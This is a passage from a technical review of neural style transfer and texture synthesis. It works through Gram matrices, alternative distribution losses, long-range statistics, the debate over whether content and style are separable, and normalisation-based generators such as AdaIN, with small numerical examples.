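The small example confirms this. The alternating image has the points (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), and the coinciding image has (1,1), (0,0), (1,1), (0,0). The squared inner products add up to 8 within the alternating image, 16 within the coinciding one and 8 between the two. The total is 8 + 16 − 2·8 = 8, the same as before.

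For this kernel, φ(x) is the list of all products x_i x_j, and its average over the image is the Gram matrix divided by M. Matching style therefore means changing one image's feature vectors until their average products match those of the other image. Li and colleagues conclude that the distributions of features in a network's layers represent an image's style.

If so, other ways to compare distributions should transfer style too. Li and colleagues tried a linear kernel, xᵀy, a Gaussian kernel and a loss that matches each channel's mean and standard deviation. All three gave acceptable stylised pictures, with some differences. In the deeper layers, for example, the linear kernel produced thick strokes and the quadratic kernel a finer grain. With a linear kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two images' channel means, so the linear kernel's result is consistent with the textures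 that Gatys and colleagues got from 1,024 means.

Other experiments suggest that the products between channels matter more. Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating Long-Range Consistency in CNN-Based Texture Generation*, kept only the diagonal of the Gram matrix and found that parts of different objects ran into each other, because the off-diagonal entries had kept together features that belong at the same place. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, also found that Gram matrices generally gave better textures than means. The results may disagree because the content image supplies much of the local structure in style transfer, whereas texture synthesis has to get all of it from the statistics. All three groups compared example pictures by eye, so the evidence is not strong on either side.

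Viewing style as a distribution also explains what happens when someone mixes two textures by averaging their Gram matrices. *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (Wang, Xia and Zhang, 2018) describes the results as a patchwork of the two textures rather than something in between. A patchwork is a correct solution because, if one texture covers half the positions and the other covers the rest, the average products over the whole image equal the mean of the two, apart from effects at the seams. To get an intermediate texture, Wang and colleagues interpolate the feature maps and then calculate the Gram matrices of the result.

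### Different features with the same Gram matrix

MMD can distinguish any two distributions if the kernel is rich enough, as the Gaussian kernel is. The quadratic kernel can't, because it compares only average products. For example, in a single channel, the activations (1,1,1,1) describe an even surface and (2,0,0,0) describe a single bright spot. Their Gram values are 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and 2² = 4, so the style loss between them is zero.

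Risser and colleagues worked out the general rule. For one channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

G/M = μ² + σ².

The even surface has μ = 1 and σ = 0, and the spot has μ = ½ and σ² = ¾, so μ² + σ² = 1 for both. The program can therefore increase a texture's contrast without changing the Gram value, as long as it lowers the mean to compensate. In the group's example, a uniform grey of about 0.707 has the same Gram value as an image that is half black and half white.

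With many channels the constraints interact, and it is less clear that such freedom remains. Risser and colleagues checked this numerically. They drew random means and covariances, prescribed different variances for the output, and searched for a linear transformation plus a shift that would produce those variances without changing the Gram matrix. They found a solution in every case they tried, for 1 to 16, 32 and 64 channels. Real images may not be able to produce all the activations these calculations allow, but brightness and contrast do drift across synthesised textures, which is the defect they were trying to explain. The drift gets worse as the output gets larger, though carefully tuning the settings for each image can partly hide it.

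Subtracting the means before multiplying removes this ambiguity. Wang and colleagues write the Gram matrix divided by M as the covariance matrix plus the product of the means. The centred version keeps only the covariance, which distinguishes the even surface from the spot. On its own, though, the covariance can't distinguish (1,1,1,1) from (5,5,5,5), since neither varies. Wang and colleagues report that the centred version gives textures of comparable quality.

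Risser and colleagues added a loss that pushes the histogram of each channel's activations towards the source's. Their program remaps the current activations so that their histogram matches the source's, then penalises the squared distance between the activations before and after remapping. If the source is (1,1,1,1) and the current image has (2,0,0,0), the remapped values are all 1 and the penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Comparing the histograms directly would not work, because a tiny change in an activation usually leaves it in the same bin, so the gradient is zero. The textures became more stable and needed about 700 steps, whereas the original method was sometimes still unstable after 1,000.

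But histograms can't replace the Gram matrix. In the example with blue paint and curved strokes, each channel has two ones and two zeros in both images, so the histograms are identical even though the images differ. Risser and colleagues found that using histograms alone could break up small structures, and they got their best results by combining the histogram and Gram losses.

*A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis* (Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues, 2020) proposed a single loss that covers the entire distribution of feature vectors. The program picks a random direction in feature space and projects every feature vector onto it, which leaves one number per position. It sorts these numbers for each image and takes the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists. Then it averages the result over many directions.

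Along the axis of the first channel, the alternating and coinciding images both give the sorted list (0, 0, 1, 1), so the difference is zero. Along the diagonal between the two axes, the alternating image gives 0.71 at all four positions and the coinciding image gives (0, 0, 1.41, 1.41), so the mean squared difference is 0.5. A histogram loss compares values only along the channels' axes, while a comparison along random directions also detects differences in how the channels combine. If the loss is zero over all directions, the two distributions are identical.

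Heitz and colleagues used as many directions as the layer has channels and drew new ones at every step. Their loss took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long to compute as the Gram loss. Minimising it also lowered the Gram loss, but not vice versa. Their textures were evenly sharp and looked consistent at different sizes, whereas the Gram loss produced oscillating contrast. Their loss seems to be the upper limit for the approach, because no statistic that ignores positions can extract more from the chosen layers than the complete distribution.

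### Patterns that repeat over a distance

Even the complete distribution doesn't determine how features are arranged. In an example from Heitz and colleagues, an image with light and dark squares placed at random can have exactly the same feature distribution as a checkerboard. Their solution lets the user supply a map of tags, in this case one for the light squares and another for the dark, and matches the distribution for each tag separately. This works only because the user's map supplies the arrangement.

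Berger and Memisevic included deeper layers, up to pool5, but the result still lacked regularity even though pool5's receptive field covered the whole image. They attribute this to the limited number of channels. The Gram matrix compares features only at the same position, so a layer would need many shifted copies of each feature to represent spacing this way. Liu and Gousseau (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints*, tried larger filters and more layers, but neither solved the problem.

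Berger and Memisevic therefore shift one of the feature maps before multiplying. For a horizontal shift of δ positions, the entry for channels i and j is the average of F_i(x,y) · F_j(x+δ,y) over the image. Suppose a single channel has the activations (1,0,1,0) in one image and (1,1,0,0) in another. The squared activations add up to 2 in both, so the ordinary Gram entry is the same. With a shift of one position, the products add up to 0 for the first image and 1 for the second, so the shifted entry distinguishes them. It still doesn't record where in the image the pattern begins, so the program can produce new arrangements.

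The right shift depends on the texture. For a brick wall at pool2, shifts of 4 or 8 positions worked well, while 16 or 32 moved the comparison past the neighbouring bricks and contributed nothing. Berger and Memisevic saw no harm from including unhelpful shifts, so they used a fixed range for every image. Their method produced brick walls with regular rows but took about 80% more computing time. When they treated a portrait as a texture, the eyes stayed level and the chin stayed below the mouth.

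A repeating pattern also produces strong peaks in an image's Fourier spectrum, which gives the strength of each spatial frequency. Liu and Gousseau add a penalty for the distance between the current image and the nearest image with the source's spectrum. The penalty restored checkerboards and brick walls with almost no extra computation. It made a façade with windows more regular, though not fully convincing, and it failed on a pattern with a more complicated global structure.

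The two remedies are closely related because the squared spectrum of a channel is the Fourier transform of the channel's products with shifted copies of itself, so either one determines the other. Wang and colleagues derive the Gram matrix, its centred version, the shifted correlations and the spectrum from one model, a Gaussian distribution with the same statistics at every position. This helps explain why shifts and spectra both repair large regular patterns. All four therefore describe only means and pairwise products. *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss* (2022) combined long-range constraints with the loss that covers the complete distribution.

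The small examples used so far show how the statistics differ. "Same" means a loss based on the statistic would be zero for that pair of images.

| Statistic | Alternating and coinciding channels | (1,1,1,1) and (2,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) and (1,1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel means | Same | Different | Same |
| Gram matrix | Different | Same | Same |
| Histogram of each channel | Same | Different | Same |
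| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Different | Different | Same |
| Gram matrix with a shift of one step | Different | Different | Different |

### Comparison with human categories

A synthesised texture can look convincing even if the statistics behind it don't group textures as people do. For example, two images might both look striped to a person but have very different Gram matrices. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the two groupings match.

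They used the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 classes of 120 images each. The classes are named with words people use for textures, such as striped, blotchy, woven and bumpy, and human annotators assigned the images to them. The researchers calculated the images' Gram matrices at five layers in each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and several ResNets. For each layer, a clustering program without access to the labels sorted the images into 47 groups by the distance between their Gram matrices.

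The group then measured the mutual information between the clusters and the human classes, meaning how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. With 47 equally common classes, the maximum is log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The mutual information increased with depth in most networks, but the best result was only about 2.7 bits. Sorting the images without error into six or seven equal groups would give as much information.

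The figure is a lower estimate of what the matrices contain, because the clustering relies on plain distances, to which strongly active channels tend to contribute most. A classifier trained on the labels could give more weight to the entries that matter. This difference in method may partly explain the gap between this result and the 87.7% accuracy on objects. The maximum of 5.5 bits may also be unattainable, because annotators could give an image several attributes, while the calculation allows it only one class. Having a group of people sort the same images would provide a better standard of comparison.

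de Paolis and colleagues also asked whether networks that resemble the visual system more closely group textures in a more human way. For this they used Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts neural responses in the visual cortex and human behaviour in object recognition. They compared each network's best texture result with seven of these scores. None of the correlations was significant. The coefficients ranged from −0.03 for behaviour to −0.26 for the visual area V2, and the smallest p-value was 0.41.

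They conclude that texture perception depends on mechanisms that networks trained to recognise objects do not usually model. The data are consistent with this but hardly establish it. With 12 networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Eleven of the 12 also come from just four architecture families. The result is evidence against a strong link, and it does not support the assumption that a better model of object recognition will also provide better texture statistics. The group plans to test the synthesised images on a large number of people, which would measure more directly how the images look.

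### Texture and artistic style

A perfect account of texture perception would cover only part of what art historians mean by style. They generally use the word for traits that recur across the works of an artist, school or period. These include brushwork and colour, but also composition, perspective, the treatment of figures and the choice of subject. Berger and Memisevic are more exact than most because they add "texture" in brackets when they describe the method as rendering an image in the "style" of another.

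A Gram matrix also comes from a single picture, so it can't separate what is typical of Van Gogh from what is peculiar to one painting of a night sky. The texture of the stars counts as style as much as the brushstrokes. The matrix can't capture composition because it ignores positions, which is also what makes it useful. A cubist portrait, for example, may show a face from the front and the side at once. The style loss can capture the portrait's angular patches and muted colours, but it doesn't encode how to take a new face apart and reassemble it, and the content loss penalizes any such rearrangement.

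Risser and colleagues point out that a painting's style is often a collection of different textures laid out in a scene, such as sky, skin and cloth. A single Gram matrix for the whole canvas averages these textures, so sky texture can end up on a face. In their version, the user paints matching masks on both pictures, and the program computes separate statistics for each region. This let them transfer the painted look of eyes and lips to the eyes and lips of a portrait photograph. It also changed the sitter's hair and eye colour, so the portrait lost some of the person's identity.

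## Blending two images in one optimisation

Style transfer combines the content loss and the style loss in a single search for an image. In their best-known examples, Gatys and colleagues took the content from a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront and the style from one painting at a time. The program goes through these steps:

1. Resize the painting to the size of the photograph, so that both supply details on comparable scales.
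2. Run the painting through VGG-19 and store the Gram matrices of conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1.
3. Run the photograph through the network and store its activations in conv4_2.
4. Fill a new image with white noise.
5. Run the new image through the network and calculate the total loss from the stored values.
6. Carry the gradient of this loss back to the pixels, change them and return to step 5.

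The total loss is

L = α · L_content + β · L_style,

where α and β are weights that the user chooses. Within the style loss, each of the five layers has a weight of 1/5. To change the pixels, Gatys and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates from the last few gradients how the slope is changing and picks its next step accordingly. They found that it worked best for making images. A picture of about 512×512 pixels could take up to an hour on a graphics processor of the time.

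### Why the result is not a double exposure

Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel also minimises the sum of two losses. If a pixel has the value p in one photograph and a in the other, the value x that minimises (x − p)² + (x − a)² is (p + a)/2. Both losses compare pixels at the same position, so every edge of either photograph stays where it was, at half its contrast. The result looks like two transparent scenes on top of each other.

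A small example shows what changes when one loss ignores positions. It has a single channel with four positions, and the program sets the activations directly. The photograph's activations are (1,0,0,0) and the painting's are (0,0,2,1), so the painting's Gram value is 2² + 1² = 5. With α = 1 and β = 8, the losses are as follows.

| Activations | Content loss | Style loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
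| Photograph: (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Painting: (0,0,2,1) | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Average of the two: (0.5,0,1,0.5) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 2.28 |
| Best solution: (2,0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.63 |

The average has a faint trace of the painting in the last two positions. The best solution responds only where the photograph does, but more strongly, because the channel is more active in the painting. Neither loss is zero at this solution. The content loss pulls the first activation down with a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1, and the weighted style loss pulls it up with a gradient of −1. These cancel, so the search stops.

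In a real network the program can only change pixels, and each pixel affects many activations, but the same principle applies. The style loss doesn't depend on where the swirls appear in *The Starry Night*, so the program can put similar swirls wherever they raise the content loss least.

### The balance between content and style

Only the ratio α/β affects the result, because multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change which image is best. At α/β = 10⁻⁴, Gatys and colleagues got a texture from the painting with hardly any of the photograph in it. At 10⁻¹, the photograph was easy to recognise but had taken on little of the painting's style. The useful ratios lay in between, and they chose one for each painting. For the riverfront, they used 5×10⁻⁴ with Picasso and Kandinsky, 8×10⁻⁴ with Van Gogh, 10⁻³ with Turner and 5×10⁻³ with Munch.

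The content and style losses have different scales, so a ratio of 10⁻³ does not mean that style counts a thousand times as much as content. The same ratio may also have a different effect in another program. The conference paper's equation for the content loss sums the squared differences, but its description of the algorithm defines the loss as a mean. For conv4_2 and a 512×512-pixel image, the two differ by a factor of about a million.

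Gatys and colleagues stress that the user can move smoothly between the two extremes. This is convenient for making pictures, but we can learn little about the network from it. A weighted average of two photographs also changes smoothly as the weights change, and that doesn't show that pixels represent the two scenes separately.

### Matching content at conv2_2 or conv4_2

The choice of content layer also affects how the images blend. Gatys and colleagues rendered one photograph twice in the style of Lyonel Feininger's *Jesuiten III*, using the same ratio of content weight to style weight (α/β = 10⁻³). When they matched the content at conv2_2, the result looked like the photograph with the painting's texture laid over it. When they matched it at conv4_2, the photograph's edges and colours changed to suit the painting, but the scene remained recognisable.

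The order of the layers explains much of this. VGG-19 computes everything after conv2_2 from the activations in conv2_2, so an image that matched the photograph exactly there would also have the photograph's Gram matrices at conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, whatever the painting looked like. Only the Gram matrices at conv1_1 and conv2_1 could differ, and only slightly, because inversion from conv2_2 recovers the photograph almost perfectly. An exact match at conv4_2 fixes only the Gram matrix at conv5_1. The Gram matrices at the other four style layers, which come earlier, can vary to the extent that different images produce the same activations at conv4_2.

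*Content Aware Neural Style Transfer* (2016) also concludes that a shallow content layer such as conv2_1 leaves little freedom to restyle the photograph. However, some of the difference between the two pictures in the Feininger comparison may come from the weight given to content. For a given image, conv2_2 has four times as many activations as conv4_2, so if the program sums the squared differences, the same α/β can give the content more weight at conv2_2.

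### Matching style in one layer or five

In their August 2015 preprint, Gatys and colleagues varied the style layers, using Kandinsky's *Composition VII* as the style image. They began with conv1_1 alone and added one layer at a time, dividing the weight equally among the layers in use. As in texture synthesis without a content image, conv1_1 can describe only colours and very fine grain, while each deeper layer adds larger structures. The results with all five layers were smoother and more continuous, and usually the most appealing.

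"Style" in this method covers whatever range of scales the user selects. Nikulin and Novak (2016), in *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used this choice of scales to separate colour from form. They matched the output to a photograph of a cat, position by position, at conv1_1, conv2_1, conv4_1 and conv4_2, and took only the Gram matrices of conv3_1 and conv5_1 from a cubist picture. The cat became more angular but kept its original colours. Lowering the weight of the usual style loss did not give the same result.

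In this experiment, three of the usual style layers supplied content. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) uses the same set of layers for both losses, with the style weights concentrated in the early layers and the content weights in the later ones. The same VGG-19 layer can therefore supply either content or style, depending on whether the program compares its activations position by position or through a Gram matrix.

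### The starting image

The search can also begin from the photograph or the painting instead of white noise. Gatys and colleagues tried both at α/β = 10⁻³ and compared the results with four images started from different samples of noise. The starting image biased the layout somewhat but did not seem to have a strong effect. They preferred noise because each new sample gives a new picture, whereas a fixed starting image always leads to essentially the same one.

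Nikulin and Novak took the opposite view, writing that the starting point has "a tremendous influence". When they started from the painting and ran 500 iterations of L-BFGS, some of the painting's objects remained in the result. The style loss is zero at the painting itself, so only the content loss acts to remove the painted objects. *Content Aware Neural Style Transfer* also reports that, with the same loss and weights, images that started from the photograph ended up much closer to it than images that started from noise. The groups used different pictures and may have stopped their searches at different points, which could account for the disagreement. If two starting points lead to visibly different pictures, the search has not found a unique best image.

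*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) reports that most later work starts from the photograph, which can make the content loss small enough to leave out. The riverfront may then survive because the program never moved far from the photograph, so such a picture is no evidence that conv4_2 preserved the scene. The riverfront images that Gatys and colleagues published are better evidence, because they all started from noise and the layout could only have come through the stored activations.

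### The argument for separability

The "key finding" of the preprint is that the network's representations of content and style are separable, and the conference version calls them "well separable". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A single image can approximately satisfy the content loss for one picture and the style loss for another.
2. People who look at this image see the content of one picture and the style of the other.
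3. Therefore the network represents content and style separably.

Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that usually no image matches both sources perfectly. An image that matches the photograph perfectly at conv4_2 also has the photograph's Gram matrix at conv5_1, a later layer, so the style loss can't reach zero unless the painting happens to have the same matrix. This rules out separability in the strong sense that any content can go with any style without interference, but not in the weaker sense that a user can change one a good deal without disturbing the other much.

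The claim about viewers rests on example pictures. Gatys and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the result "looks like" the style image and shows the objects and scenery of the content image, and they acknowledge that this criterion is neither precise nor universally agreed. They offer *The Starry Night* as a counterexample because they think nobody can reproduce its style without shapes that resemble stars. Nikulin and Novak found that repetitive, uniform styles transferred very well but that Renaissance and Baroque paintings did not, because the Gram matrix averages dramatic lighting over the whole canvas. Wang and colleagues asked 30 online participants per comparison which of two pictures more closely resembled the style image, but the answers don't show whether people still recognised the content.

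The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. The content loss and the style loss use two summaries of the activations, and by construction the first keeps positions while the second discards them. The experiment shows that a program can control both summaries at once. In the example with four positions, both summaries came from a single channel, and the program still found a solution that kept the photograph's layout and came close to the painting's overall activity. That channel could hardly be a content unit or a style unit, and nobody had trained it to recognise anything. Li and colleagues' account of style as a distribution fits this reading, because removing the positions from a layer's feature vectors leaves a distribution.

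The two summaries can come from different networks. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network transferred style poorly, while the other did much better with the same code. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues took the content loss from the ordinary ResNet50 and the style loss from a different network, and the transfer still worked. They concluded that the choice of network matters a great deal for the style loss and very little for the content loss. A convincing blend therefore does not prove that a single network represents content and style separately.

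### Looking for separate units or directions

Testing the stronger claim requires looking at the activations. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) examined the 2,048 units in the last stage of ResNet50. They used style transfer to give each photograph five textures. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape, and two different photographs with the same treatment share a texture. If a unit's responses to images that share a shape are strongly correlated, the unit carries information about shape, and likewise for texture.

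From these correlations they estimated that 349 dimensions encode shape and 692 encode texture, which leaves 1,007 for everything else. These estimates are based on the layer's total scores for shape and texture, so they do not identify 349 particular units that respond only to shape. The group also trained a small network to mark out the objects in an image using the activations of only the highest-ranked shape units or only the highest-ranked texture units. In the ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs, the texture units did better at this than the shape units. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies more on texture. It also suggests that the texture units carry a lot of information about outlines, which would be unexpected if separate units encoded shape and texture.

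A network might still separate content and style by encoding each as a direction that combines many units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for such directions using a set of images where each shares its content with 99 others and its style with 99 others. It compares three methods: regrouping the existing units, rotating the axes defined by those units, and applying any invertible transformation, which may also stretch and skew the axes.

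The test then looks for pictures with the same content, once with the supposed content part of the activations and once with the style part. If the accuracies are C and S, the score for content is (C − S)/C. Accuracies of 80% and 20% give a score of 0.75, and equal accuracies give 0. This tests separability much more directly than a blended picture does, but the result depends on how much freedom the transformation has. Skewing the axes can make two almost parallel directions perpendicular, so a separation that appears only after skewing is weaker evidence about how the network organises its activations than one that appears after regrouping.

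*StyleDecoupler* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that style is "deeply entangled" with content in modern networks. It uses DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Because DINOv2 suppresses variation in style, the method uses it as a reference for content and compares it with CLIP, which captures both, to isolate CLIP's style information. Here too the separation depends on a second network. Neither study settles whether style and content are entangled in VGG-19, whose training and architecture are different.

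### The conjecture about object recognition

Gatys and colleagues found it fascinating that a network trained only to recognise objects should allow content and style to be separated at all. They suggested a possible reason, which is that recognition requires invariance to changes that preserve an object's identity. A representation that factorises content and appearance, letting each vary without affecting the other, would be very practical for this. They also speculated that the human ability to abstract content from style, and so to create and enjoy art, may have the same origin.

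The explanation moves from invariance to factorisation, which is a different property. A network fully invariant to appearance would discard style, leaving none in its deep layers to transfer. A factorised network keeps the style information but stores it where it doesn't interfere with recognition.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure invariance and factorisation separately. Suppose changes in lighting cause a variance of 4 in a layer's responses, out of 20 for all changes to the scene. Invariance to lighting is then 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. To measure factorisation, they find the directions that contain 90% of the variance from the other changes. If 1 of the 4 units of lighting variance falls along these directions, factorisation is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

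Factorisation was consistently higher in the final layers of trained networks than in an untrained ResNet50 for all four properties tested: lighting, background, viewpoint and object pose. Invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint. This supports the idea that training can produce factorisation without erasing the information. However, some of the networks had learned without object labels, so object recognition may not be the cause. The tests also didn't cover artistic style.

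Another of their experiments addresses whether factorisation helps recognition. Using recordings from macaque visual cortex, they rotated the average responses to the object classes so that these overlapped more with the variation within each class. The rotation left invariance unchanged but reduced factorisation, and a decoder became much worse at identifying the objects.

The quality of style transfer is a poor substitute for such measurements. If recognition training produced the factorisation that style transfer needs, better classifiers should generally transfer style better. Wang and colleagues found that ResNets transferred style much worse than VGG-19 despite being better classifiers, and traced most of the problem to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A more basic problem for the conjecture is that some networks with random weights can also transfer style,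 although they have had no recognition training.

To support the conjecture, researchers would have to measure how far VGG-19 factorises content and style before and after training, using images in which the two vary independently. They would also need to train networks of the same design on the same photographs for another task. If factorisation increased equally in those networks, training for object recognition would not be responsible for the increase. Finally, they could apply the rotation from the macaque experiment to the trained VGG-19's activations, with artistic style as the variation within each class. If object recognition relies on this factorisation, the rotation should reduce accuracy.

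## Style as a scale and shift of each channel

The method of Gatys and colleagues needs a new search for every picture. In March 2016 two groups moved this work into training. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei, 2016) and *Texture Networks* (Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues, 2016) each train a second network, called a generator, that takes a photograph and returns the stylised picture in a single pass. Later work fitted many styles into one generator and found that each style needs very few numbers of its own.

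### The old losses as a training objective

Let f_W(c) be the picture that a generator with weights W makes from a photograph c, and let s be the painting. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over many photographs, of

α · L_content(f_W(c), c) + β · L_style(f_W(c), s).

These are the two losses from the slow method. At each training step, the program runs a few photographs through the generator, runs the results through a fixed VGG network and calculates the losses. It then carries the gradient back through VGG to the pixels of the results, as before. Those pixels now depend on the generator's weights, W, so the program uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back to W and changes W instead of the pixels. After training, the program no longer uses VGG.

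Johnson and colleagues used VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, and trained a generator for each painting on 80,000 photographs, which took about four hours. The generator then produced a 512×512 picture in 0.05 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for 500 steps of the search. But it only approximates the search. On 50 photographs rendered in the style of Picasso's *The Muse*, its total loss was about the same as the search's after 50 to 100 steps. Ulyanov and colleagues generated textures about 500 times faster than the search, but for some paintings their stylised pictures looked worse. Each generator could apply only one painting's style.

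Johnson and colleagues noticed that people and a cat's face stayed clear in their pictures while the background warped beyond recognition. They suggest that VGG-16 has features selective for people and animals, which are common in its training photographs, and that the generator learned to preserve those features. But they took the content loss from the second layer of VGG-16's second block, where a filter's receptive field is only 14×14 pixels, so it can hardly respond to a whole person. The cause may be something simpler, such as the sharp local contrast of a face. They did not compare VGG-16 with a loss network trained on other kinds of photographs.

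### Instance normalisation

An observation about contrast led to much better generators. The style loss pulls the contrast of the result towards that of the painting, so a pale photograph and a vivid one of the same scene should give similar pictures. The generator therefore has to remove the photograph's own contrast. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, argue that this is hard to learn with convolution and rectification, because it involves dividing by a quantity calculated over the whole image. They built the division into the network. For each channel of each image, instance normalisation calculates

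y_k = (x_k − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where x_k is the activation at position k, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions. The network then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

The earlier generators used batch normalisation, which calculates one mean and one standard deviation per channel for a whole batch of images. Suppose a batch has two photographs, and a channel's activations are (0,2) in the first and (0,6) in the second. Instance normalisation turns both into (−1,1). Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of all four values, 2, and divides by their standard deviation, 2.45. This gives (−0.82,0) and (−0.82,1.63), so the second photograph still has three times the contrast of the first.

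Ulyanov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation in their own generator and in a reconstruction of the one by Johnson and colleagues, and both produced much better pictures. However, *Improved Texture Networks* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) reports that AlexNet's classification accuracy on ImageNet was 2–3% lower with instance normalisation than with batch normalisation. One possible reason is that some of the differences between images that stylisation has to erase are useful for recognising objects.

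Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, tested whether contrast explains the improvement by training generators with each kind of normalisation on three versions of the same photographs. Instance normalisation made training faster on the original photographs. It still did after they gave all the photographs the same brightness contrast, so contrast in the pixels can't be the whole explanation. The advantage became much smaller after they used an existing generator to give all the photographs one style, different from the target. They conclude that instance normalisation removes the style of the individual photograph, so the rest of the network can be devoted to content.

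The conclusion is reasonable for the aspects of style that Gram matrices capture, but it doesn't extend to others. Johnson and colleagues had trained the existing generator with Gram matrices from VGG-16, so "the same style" in this experiment means similar Gram matrices.

### Thirty-two paintings in one network

If instance normalisation removes one style, the scale and shift that follow it might add another. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation for Artistic Style*, gave every painting its own pair of values per channel and shared everything else:

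z = γ_s · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β_s.

In conditional instance normalisation, the program switches to another painting's style by looking up a different row of scale (γ) and shift (β) values, while the filters stay the same.

One network was trained on 32 works chosen for their variety, including Munch's *The Scream*, Bruegel's *The Tower of Babel* and a Lichtenstein print. The network has about 1.6 million parameters. Each painting has its own scale and shift for each of the network's 1,603 channels, a total of 3,206 numbers, or about 0.2% of the parameters. The Gram matrix of conv4_1 alone has 131,328 distinct entries.

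For ten Monet paintings, one network with shared filters ended with a content loss only about 9% higher than ten separate networks, and the style losses did not differ significantly. Dumoulin and colleagues also mixed pairs of paintings by averaging their γ and β values. As they moved from Lichtenstein's *Bicentennial Print* to Rouault's *Head of a Clown*, the style loss for the Lichtenstein rose steadily and its traces faded from the picture.

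Adding a new painting is a stricter test, because the shared filters cannot have adapted to it. Dumoulin and colleagues froze the filters of the 32-style network and trained only a new set of scales and shifts for Monet's *Plum Trees in Blossom*. After 5,000 steps, the results were comparable to those of a network trained from scratch for 40,000 steps. But the original 32 works included another Monet, *Three Fishing Boats*, and a painting by another Impressionist, Berthe Morisot, so the filters may have suited this painting unusually well. A style unlike any of the 32 would have been a stronger test.

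So few numbers can change an image's style from Munch's to Lichtenstein's partly because rectification follows the scale and shift in most layers. For a normalised channel with activations (−1,1,−1,1), setting γ = 1 and β = 0 gives (0,1,0,1) after rectification. With β = −2, every value is negative, so rectification sets the whole channel to zero. With β = 2, the result is (1,3,1,3), and the channel is active everywhere. The shift can therefore switch a filter's contribution on or off, and this happens in many layers of the network.

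Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the shared filters may encode "elements of style", which the scales and shifts then strengthen or suppress. They say they did not test this. They also mention that the network may simply have more capacity than it uses, since smaller versions gave similar pictures.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

Huang and Belongie did away with training for each painting. Instead of learning γ and β, they calculate them from the painting's own activations:

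AdaIN(x, s) = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s).

Here x and s are the activations of one channel for the photograph and the painting. For example, let x be (1,3,1,3), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and let s be (4,4,4,4,9), with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The two images can have different sizes. The calculation has two steps:

- normalise the photograph's channel: (1,3,1,3) becomes (−1,1,−1,1);
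- multiply by 2 and add 5: the result is (3,7,3,7).

The channel now has the painting's mean and standard deviation, but its values are still high and low in the same places as in the photograph.

The complete system sends both images through VGG-19 up to conv4_1, applies this formula to all 512 channels and passes the result to a decoder, a network trained to turn such activations back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. The content loss penalises differences between the output image's conv4_1 activations and the result of the formula. The style loss compares only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in four VGG-19 layers. Li and colleagues had already tried this alternative to the Gram matrix. Stylising a 512×512 photograph with a painting the network had never processed took about 0.1 seconds, while 500 steps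 of the search took 47 seconds. That speed later made it practical to restyle whole datasets for experiments on shape and texture.

In a control experiment, Huang and Belongie gave the decoder the complete feature maps of both images instead of combining them through the formula. The outlines of objects in the painting appeared in the results. The decoder reached a low style loss but could not reduce the content loss. Means and standard deviations contain no information about position, so the formula keeps the painting's layout from reaching the decoder.

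### What two numbers per channel can and cannot set

In these networks, the scale and shift of each channel control much of what viewers call style, including colour, surface grain and the kind of stroke, but the designers trained the networks to work this way. In the network with 32 paintings, the scales and shifts are the only parameters that can differ between paintings, so they must produce any difference in style. In Huang and Belongie's system, the style loss depends only on means and standard deviations. They report that a Gram loss gave similar results, which suggests that the outcome does not depend heavily on the choice of loss.

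VGG-19 was trained only to classify objects. Its activations supply the means and standard deviations, but the decoder had to learn how a changed mean should look in the image. The experiments therefore show that channel statistics are enough for a trained generator to imitate a painting, but they don't show whether a classifier itself represents style as a scale and shift.

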